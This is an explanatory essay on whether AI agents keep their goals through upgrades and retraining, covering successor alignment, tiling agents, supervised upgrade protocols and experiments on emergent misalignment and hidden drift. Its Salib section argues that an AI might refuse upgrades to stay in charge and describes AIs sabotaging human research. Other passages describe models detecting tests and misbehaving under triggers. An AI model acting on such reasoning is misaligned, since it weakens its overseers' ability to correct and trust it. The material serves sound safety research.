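Learning can also change the concepts in a locked goal, as might happen when the library agent finds out about online borrowing. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis, because an agent's ontology is the set of things that exist in its model of the world.

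Suppose the library agent's goal gives one point for each person who borrows from an open library, and its old model of the world contains only physical libraries. After an upgrade, the model also contains a national online service, and the agent has to decide what fraction *w* of a point an online borrower is worth. With $1 million it can serve 2,000 people in a building or 10,000 online, so it should fund the online service if 10,000*w* > 2,000, or *w* > 0.2. The locked goal doesn't specify *w*, which would be near 1 for someone who sees a library as a supply of free books but near 0 for someone who sees it as a warm room open to anybody. *AGI and Lock-in* identifies shifts of this kind as especially difficult to handle.

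### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI has good reason not to upgrade itself. People worry that they can't control the goals of a system smarter than they are, and an AI that builds a smarter AI faces the same problem. *Successor alignment*, published on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, calls this the successor alignment problem.

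In Salib's first example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the computers that the first one runs on. The paper-clip AI might try to avoid this by giving its successor a copy of its objective. But if that objective counts only the clips each system makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger competitor for the same metal.

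The first AI could instead make both systems work for one shared score, or retrain itself so that there is never a second system. Salib thinks even this can fail, because a trained system may not care about the score it was trained on. Suppose training rewarded the first AI whenever it bent metal into a clip, and it came to value bending. Its successor, trained on the same score, discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips, so it is an improvement by the written objective, but a disaster for an AI that values bending.

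Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have produced it in experiments. In one that Salib describes, an AI in a virtual world collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more reward. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

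Salib expects this to happen by default in highly capable agents. Many different goals fit the same rewards, and whichever one the system pursues first gets reinforced. A concrete goal is also easier to plan around than an abstract one, just as people find it easier to plan breakfast than to maximize their number of descendants. If the library agent was rewarded for good grant decisions in training, it might have learned to value tidy applications from small towns. Its owners could give a successor the same deed and training data and get an agent that values something else.

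Salib also predicts that if AI systems made the decision, progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability. Building a smarter successor takes more ability than understanding why it is dangerous, and building one with the right goals takes more still. An AI should therefore understand the danger by the time it can improve itself, and should wait until it can align its successor. By December 2026 there was no sign of such a pause, and AI was speeding up development at Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because people still decide when to train the next model, and developers train models to do the research they are given.

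### Safer upgrades and the pressure to take risks

A faster processor doesn't change an agent's weights or goals, so the library's founders could buy one without repeating the audit. Salib accepts that this kind of improvement is relatively low-risk, but he notes that an AI that had to build its own chip factory would be easy to notice, and that a mind running thousands of times faster might face such different choices that it developed new priorities. Neither concern seems serious for an ordinary hardware upgrade, though a faster agent with the same weights gains less than a retrained one.

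An agent could also make exact copies of itself. A hundred copies of the library agent, all with identical weights, could read applications in parallel. But if an agent's goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy would try to get the metal for itself. Salib considers such goals likely, because training rewards a system only for what it does itself. An agent could reduce the risk by deleting each copy when its task ends and never letting copies make copies.

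Critics also argue that caution would restrain the wrong systems. An AI with a crude goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might upgrade sooner than one that cares about many aspects of human life, because it could more easily confirm that a successor shares its goal. This is plausible if the goal is a formula that the AI can read. But if the goal is a pattern spread across billions of weights, it may be just as hard to find and check, even if it is easy to describe in English.

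The most practical objection is that somebody else will build the successor anyway. If a model refuses to help, its developer can retrain it or use another, and a rival company can continue its own work. Salib replies that the first few AI systems capable of improving themselves might coordinate better than people do, partly because they could show each other their code. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs.

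If rivals may replace an agent that refuses to upgrade, the agent has to weigh that risk against the risk that its successor won't share its goal. Suppose the library agent's successor would have a 60% chance of sharing its goal. If refusing would give the agent a 90% chance of staying in charge, it should refuse. If refusing would give it only a 50% chance, and the likely replacement would not value libraries at all, it should build the successor, even before counting any gain in ability. Competition therefore puts cautious agents at a disadvantage and also gives them more reason to accept risky upgrades.

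### Why an agent cannot simply prove its successor safe

An agent could require proof before it built anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied "tiling agents", which approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals, which then approve others. They chose the name because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Let *T* be a system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a smarter agent will think of actions that it can't foresee. It has to trust the rule, and this is where the argument breaks down:

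1. The agent knows that its successor will do something only if *T* proves that it is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent must get from "*T* proves this action safe" to "this action is safe", whatever the action turns out to be.
3. *T* must therefore prove the statement "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" for every claim *P* that an action is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that *T* can prove this about *P* only if it can already prove *P* itself.
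5. If the agent could trust all its successor's proofs in this way, *T* would prove every action safe, including giving away the whole endowment.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's discovery that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". If we add "*P* is false" to *T* as an axiom, the enlarged system can prove that *T* doesn't prove *P*. But if *T* doesn't prove *P*, adding "*P* is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. "*P* is false" therefore contradicts *T*, so *T* proves *P*.

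One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker formal system. An agent can use *T* plus an axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, and then trust a successor that uses plain *T*. With a stack of 100 such axioms, it could approve a chain of 100 successors, each with one axiom fewer. The last could approve no more, and each successor would be able to prove less than its predecessor, even though it was meant to be an upgrade.

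Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle and extended them to environments the agent only partly knows. They had only a very crude version for agents that reason with probabilities. New evidence can overturn a judgement that something is probably safe, whereas a proof stays valid as the agent learns more. They also lacked a good rule for agents with limited computing power, which can't search for the best successor. Accepting any successor that seems good enough is too weak a standard.

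In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) has the agent prove that a safety proof will exist when it is needed, rather than prove safety directly. The agent can prove this because its successor's rule is never to act without a proof, and this avoids the forbidden step from "*T* proves it" to "it is true". Payor expects the method to be brittle, and people who rely on the agent still have to believe that what *T* proves is true.

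### Trust without proof

Much of the recent work no longer relies on proof. Abram Demski, one of the main researchers in this area, describes in *Seeking collaborators* losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because results about probabilities seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that only needs to be confident in its successor may avoid the obstacle.

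In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another, which can be its own later self, if it wouldn't choose to modify the other when it had the chance. Many ordinary ways of deciding fail this test. For example, the agent that reconsiders every month whether to check a builder's invoices would gain by rewriting itself into one that checks at random.

The agents in *Understanding Trust* use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. In its simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, another produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If rewards depend only on that behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying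 because no real agent can plan its response to every situation in one calculation, and because this simple agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

They therefore also studied an agent that makes one decision at a time, which can fall into traps. Suppose it has to press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. The theorem assumes that no such traps arise and that each self-modification can change only one later response.

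It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that assumption. If the estimate is wrong by at most *ε*, the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than *ε*. The guarantee becomes exact only if learning shrinks the error to zero for every possible self-modification at once.

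Demski's *Understanding trust project update*, from January 2026, mentions a second paper that drops the assumption that self-modifications always work as intended, and instead gives any action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Demski also hopes for a theory that can handle changes of ontology. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, the current project models human scientific progress and AI progress as two reasoners with limited computing power, and studies when one should trust the other.

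These theorems concern whether an agent would want to change how it decides. The library agent's owner has a different worry, that retraining could change the agent's goal even if neither of them wanted it to.

### Upgrading in small, supervised steps

To limit accidents, *AGI and Lock-in* (by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) suggests starting with a trusted system and experimenting to find the smallest change that gives it a new skill. To teach the library agent about a new type of bond, its owners might try hundreds of short training runs and keep the one that least affected its decisions about grants. They would still need to test the result, because even a tiny edit to the weights can change behaviour a great deal.

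The testers then simulate situations that the new version might meet, especially those where a mistake would be serious. For the library agent, these could include a market crash or a trustee who tries to divert money. If the testers are at least as capable as the new version, they can work out how it might recognise a test and remove the clues. They can also check its internal activity for signs that it is trying to work out whether it is being tested, which may mean it intends to behave differently when it isn't. The cheapest tests come first, and the owners pay for more extreme ones only if those results, or what they already know about the system, suggest danger.

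Once the new version is at work, earlier copies supervise it. For example, a version that has spent months on bond research needs approval for each new strategy from copies that have spent only a few hours on the subject. Those copies may not know whether every decision is the best one, but they can block anything catastrophic, and they have had less exposure to whatever might have changed the newer version's goals. The owners also reset the system to a tested state as often as the work allows, which gives it less time to drift and lets the testers concentrate on short inputs.

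If a system is slightly stronger than its testers, no single tester can follow everything it does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest using many weaker testers with more total computing power, which together could check each of its decisions. They present this as a hope, borrowed from work by Paul Christiano and others. A large gain in capability depends on this step.

For complicated goals, they think it may be better to have one carefully protected group of systems interpret the goal than to check whether every system has absorbed all of it. Testers could then check two simpler things about the other systems, whether they predict the interpreters' answers reasonably well and whether they intend to follow those answers. A bond trader that doesn't know whether an online service counts as a library would ask the interpreters instead of guessing from its own version of the goal.

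Testers cannot produce every input that a system might meet. A system could behave well until it saw the prime factors of a particular enormous number, which it could verify instantly but no tester could calculate, or until it met a situation that takes years to unfold. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends close supervision whenever a system meets an input that the testers could not have produced, and better tools for reading its internal activity. The material that testers examine can also corrupt them. If even a few of them suspect this, they can raise the alarm and have both the testers and the tested system reset.

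The founders could keep the frozen library agent running as the first supervisor of its successors. It would compare their decisions with its own and report differences to the trustees. This is the job the frozen agent's audit best supports, and newer versions would do the competitive work. The frozen agent's judgement will be least useful on matters that have changed most since it was frozen.

### How small risks add up

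Even a careful procedure sometimes fails. If each upgrade has an independent probability *p* of losing the goal, the goal survives *n* upgrades with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| Chance of losing the goal at each upgrade | After 10 upgrades | After 100 upgrades | After 1,000 upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Tests that catch nine failures in ten reduce a 1% risk per upgrade to 0.1%, which raises an agent's chance of keeping its goals through 100 upgrades from 37% to about 90%. An agent that expects 1,000 upgrades needs tests that catch 99 failures in 100 to have the same chance.

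This is why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were interested in proof. Statistical tests leave a new risk at every upgrade, whereas a chain of proofs is as reliable as its axioms. If there is a 5% chance that the axioms are wrong, that risk stays at 5% however many upgrades follow. But someone would first have to express "puts libraries first" as a precise statement about billions of weights, and nobody knows how to do that.

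The table assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely when the same team uses the same tests every time. Two independent tests that each catch 90% of failures together catch 99%, but if they share a blind spot, the second may add nothing. Shared blind spots can also make a long chain of upgrades safer than the table suggests. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a test catches every failure and a 10% chance that it catches none. It still catches 90% on average, but the goal has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 upgrades, compared with 37% if the failures were independent. The owner cannot know which kind of test it is, and if it catches nothing, everyone else who relies on it is unprotected at the same time.

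One failure can also lead to others, because a successor whose goal has shifted may help to choose and test the next one, and by its new standards a faithful copy of the original would look defective. Small changes can also add up even if every upgrade passes its test. The trustees might apply their two-point limit on changes in the rural branches' share of the money by comparing each model only with the one before. The share could then fall by 1.9 points a year, from 40% to 21% in a decade, without any model failing. If they compared every model with the original agent, the trustees would see the trend after two years.

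The risk may not stay constant either. If it started at 1% and halved with each upgrade because the agent got better at checking its successors, the total risk would never exceed about 2%, however many upgrades followed. If it started at 0.1% but grew by a tenth with each upgrade because successors got harder to check, the goal would have only about a 30% chance of surviving 50 upgrades.

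## Do today's training methods preserve a model's goals through an upgrade?

The risk of losing the goal in an upgrade depends on how training changes a network whose skills and values share the same weights. Suppose the library's founders want their agent to handle a new type of bond. They fine-tune it on 6,000 worked examples, which means continuing its training on this small set, and hope it will get better at bonds while treating rural branches exactly as before. Experiments with language models suggest that such narrow training can change far more than the skill it teaches, especially if the examples are flawed.

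### How a narrow lesson can change a whole model

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and asserted that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. How often it appears depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

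Betley and colleagues also ran a version that kept the flawed code but had users request it as teaching material, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. In the original experiment, then, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide a flaw. Some researchers think the model treats the examples as evidence about their author and revises a general picture of its own character. Others think training changes the weights in whatever way improves performance on the task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour.

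Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training. They then expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

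An increase from 10% to 55%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.5. The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training the models on good answers to the same questions changed hardly anything, so the harm came from the content of the examples and not from retraining itself.

The two newest models changed least, possibly because developers are making models more resistant to change. But the fine-tuning method modified only part of Qwen3.8's unusual network, which might explain its result just as well. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

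### What harmless training wears away

The founders wouldn't knowingly train their agent on bad advice, but ordinary material can also do damage. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained several models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. After this training, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) worked 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and the models scored lower on tests of their values. *VISA* (2026) reports the same kind of shift in values after training on new facts, and also finds that enforcing particular values makes a model lose knowledge.

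Kaplan (2026) reports a more reassuring result in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, after fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. When asked whether it would take resources or power beyond what its task needed, the model declined 95.6% of the time before the training and 96.6% after. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 79%, although a test with only 35 questions can't reliably detect a drop of that size. Harmless training may therefore weaken a model's refusals more easily than it makes the model seek power or resources.

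### Training on the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the usual method, a model learns to reproduce answers that somebody else wrote. This can change its behaviour a lot and cause catastrophic forgetting. In on-policy training, the model learns from feedback on its own answers, so it tends to stay closer to what it already does. Reinforcement learning, the best-known version, makes high-scoring answers more likely, and several studies have found that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But it needs a way to score answers, which the founders might have for bond trades and probably lack for judging a branch's needs.

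*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on-policy without scores. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher gets a question and an expert's worked answer, while the student gets only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. This works because a model can often follow an example that it couldn't have produced. On a test of using software tools, the model solved 42% of problems without the worked answers and 100% with them.

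Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with supervised fine-tuning it quickly lost the earlier ones. In another test, they taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Self-distillation reached 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for supervised fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, self-distillation scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning 80%.

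Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a capable model to start with. On chemistry, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes failures of related methods in models that reason before answering. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, used self-distillation to raise one such model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%.

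The tests for forgetting covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, programming and following instructions. A model could score the same on all of these after training and still pursue different goals. On-policy training can also cause emergent misalignment. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to cheat for rewards during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It then behaved badly on six other tests, including one for sabotage.

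In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, using either its own wrong answers or another model's. Every training example included an instruction to give wrong answers. When that instruction was present later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on self-generated answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Training a model on its own answers, the method that best protects skills, therefore protects conduct only partially and unreliably.

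### Rehearsing old work

Another way to prevent forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new training. Developers often no longer have the original data, so Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, had a frozen copy of the model generate questions and answers from descriptions of four old tasks. ("Self-preservation" here means keeping abilities, not avoiding shutdown.) They then measured forgetting on four tasks that were not replayed, covering science, common sense and arithmetic.

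These are the results for a model with 4 billion weights that was learning to recognise the stance a text takes:

| Training data | Gain on the new task | Average change on the four other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New examples only | +27.77 points | −4.34 points |
| New examples and one old task | +27.74 | −3.99 |
| New examples and stored examples of four old tasks | +27.86 | +0.86 |
| New examples and self-written examples of the same four | +27.85 | +1.07 |

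The model's own examples worked as well as real ones, and they also protected skills the model hadn't practised. Cho and colleagues also told the model what it was about to learn and let it choose which two of the four old tasks to practise. It then kept 95.7% of the answers it had got right on the other tasks, compared with 92.9% when the choice was random. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights gained nothing from choosing. In a single trial run, the researchers had a model propose extra tasks of its own, and it got worse at everything they tested, including the new task.

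Replay is less attractive when it must replace new examples. In a smaller test with the total fixed at 256 examples, using 59 of them for replay reduced the worst loss on any other task from 1.56 points to 0.68, but it also reduced the gain on the new task from 1.17 points to 0.49.

Replay can protect refusals as well as skills. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, adding 3,000 safety examples to the 60,000 chemistry samples brought the jailbreak success rate back to about 2% and reversed most of the drop in value scores. The library's founders could do the same by mixing old grant decisions into the bond training. They would have to choose decisions that show what the agent is for, such as refusing to raise the fund's returns by underfunding a small branch.

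### Holding a trait in place

Developers can also act on a model's character directly. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Researchers find a vector by comparing the network's activity when its responses show the trait and when they don't. They can then track how far fine-tuning moves a model in that direction.

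The same vectors can limit the change. The trainer adds the unwanted direction to the network's activity during training and removes it afterwards. Because the trait is already present, training builds less of it into the weights. In tests on two small open models, this reduced unwanted shifts with little loss on a test of general knowledge. The method protects only against traits that somebody has thought to look for, and "puts libraries first" would need its own vector.

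Nadaf did the opposite, removing a group of such directions throughout training so that the model couldn't use them. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random group of directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the behaviour in the training examples. This failure is harmless when the examples teach bad advice, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn something useful under the same restriction. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the misalignment. All these results come from one model with 14 billion weights.

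OpenAI has tried strengthening good traits before any harmful training happens. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better than one trained with the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 other alignment tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. When the researchers later trained both models to give bad medical advice, the first model's scores still fell, but by less than the other's. The researchers haven't yet isolated the cause.

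### Why keeping skills is weak evidence about goals

Most of this research comes from work on catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that the standard methods aim to keep learned tasks and not alignment. A formula from Yu and colleagues helps to explain why this matters. If a model is already at its best on its old tasks, a small training step on a new task increases its error on the old ones by about

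(*η*²/2) *g*ᵀ*Hg*,

where *g* is the direction in which the new task pulls the weights, *η* is the size of the step, and *H* describes how sensitive the old tasks are to movement in each direction. If the weights move by 0.1 in a direction with a sensitivity of 100, the error rises by 0.5. In a direction with a sensitivity of 1, it rises by only 0.005. Yu and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks.

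*H* covers only the tasks that somebody has measured. If moving the weights in one direction makes the library agent favour city branches without affecting any of those tasks, that direction has zero sensitivity and the penalty does not restrict movement along it. A method could therefore preserve every tested skill and still lose the goal.

Experiments that vary how hard a model is trained also suggest that skills and goals need separate tests. When Cho and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of 30, a small model learned its new task slightly better and kept 97% of its earlier correct answers instead of 82%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

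There is much less evidence about what happens to goals over several updates. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), each round of updating risks eroding what earlier rounds established, and training on a sequence of new tasks weakens safety and the ability to follow instructions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that each generation of models expresses a more consistent set of values than the last. But the training that turns a base model into an assistant shifts those values in a direction that depends on the developer's training methods. Successive models can therefore become more consistent in their values without keeping the original ones.

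In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions in 54 runs. The values that all the models shared were present from the first version to the last, and no model adopted a value that favoured deception or seeking power. This is encouraging for a frozen agent that edits its own harness. It is only weak evidence about retraining, because the weights never changed and models may not act on the values they state. Nobody seems to have followed one model's goals through a long series of weight updates. An owner would need such a study to estimate the risk of each upgrade.

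### Whether anyone would notice a failure

An owner who can't prevent every failure could still restore the old weights if somebody detects the problem, but standard tests can miss it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of flawed code and ordinary helpful answers, as might happen by accident with a large dataset. When 20% of the examples were flawed, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers as code.

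Recipes gave a similar result. When a fifth of the recipes in a model's training mixture were for poisonous fish dishes, the model behaved well until a question mentioned the sea or fishing. If some of the library agent's bond examples came from a dishonest trader, the agent might likewise treat every branch fairly until an application mentioned bonds. Further training on 10,000 good examples mostly repaired the model trained on flawed code. Its misbehavior rate under the code instruction fell to 0.41%, which was still ten times its rate on the ordinary questions.

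Reasoning can hide a change as well. Kaplan replaced some of the correct medical answers in his training set with subtly harmful ones, then tested the same retrained weights with reasoning switched on and off. The table shows how much less often each version turned down extra resources or power than the version trained only on correct answers:

| Harmful share of the training data | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
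|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

The drops of about one point could have been due to chance. An auditor who tested the 75% version in its normal setting would have passed it, and its operator might later have turned reasoning off to save money. Readings of the network's internal activity did reveal the change. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it doesn't seem to have been plotting. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler appeared to hide part of the drift.

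A single overall score can also hide what has changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of retrained models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions that most studies use. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' Δ differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception. And a model that behaves well in conversation may not do so when it acts as an agent. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model more safety training, it looked aligned in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

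Capable models also suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show that suspicion improved the model's behavior, and Kaplan found, though in much smaller models, that the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much drift as the others. But if a model nearly always suspects a test, its good results provide little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

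In a risk report, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed the report in October 2026, and its best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Each upgrade that makes the models more capable therefore weakens the case that the risk is low, even if their goals stay the same.

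Inspecting a network's internal activity would help, because it doesn't rely on the model's answers. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that it had proved difficult to explain completely how a model works. Tools that translate internal activity into text were making better progress. Anthropic already based some of its monitors on them, though the team didn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They might alert the library's auditors to something suspicious, but the auditors couldn't use them to certify that a new version still puts libraries first.

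A frozen original makes these checks easier. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel out when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, he could detect a drop of about three points in a model that usually answered well. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions, so a one-point drop would take about 300. The founders can ask that many, and they can keep asking the old agent new questions for as long as they keep its weights.

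### Whether a careful upgrade stays competitive

When the upgrade is small, methods that preserve a model's old behaviour have barely reduced its gains and have sometimes increased them. The larger models learned more from self-distillation than from supervised fine-tuning, and extra replay left the gain on the new task almost unchanged. In the workflow tests by Yu and colleagues, which changed no weights, preserving the old behaviour also raised success on the hard tasks from 23.9% to 33.4%. The main drawbacks were the extra computing and time, which might lead a rival in a hurry to skip these methods.

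For some upgrades, the founders may not need to retrain. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the original model the right article about each disaster, it answered 91% of questions correctly, compared with 89% after self-distillation. On the indirect questions, it scored 100%, compared with 98% after self-distillation. The comparison favours the original model because in practice a search tool sometimes finds the wrong article. Still, a frozen agent with good retrieval can match a retrained one on new facts.

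Self-distillation is less suited to large upgrades because it works by keeping a model close to what it already does. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty using it to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first. Training models to reason may be behind much of the progress since 2024, so a rival that accepts bigger changes can make gains that this method can't easily deliver. Most of the experiments on preserving skills or character used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and none compared a carefully preserved model with a freely trained one over several generations. An owner can therefore expect to add a skill fairly easily, but these experiments don't show how hard it would be to keep up with the leading models while holding the goal fixed.
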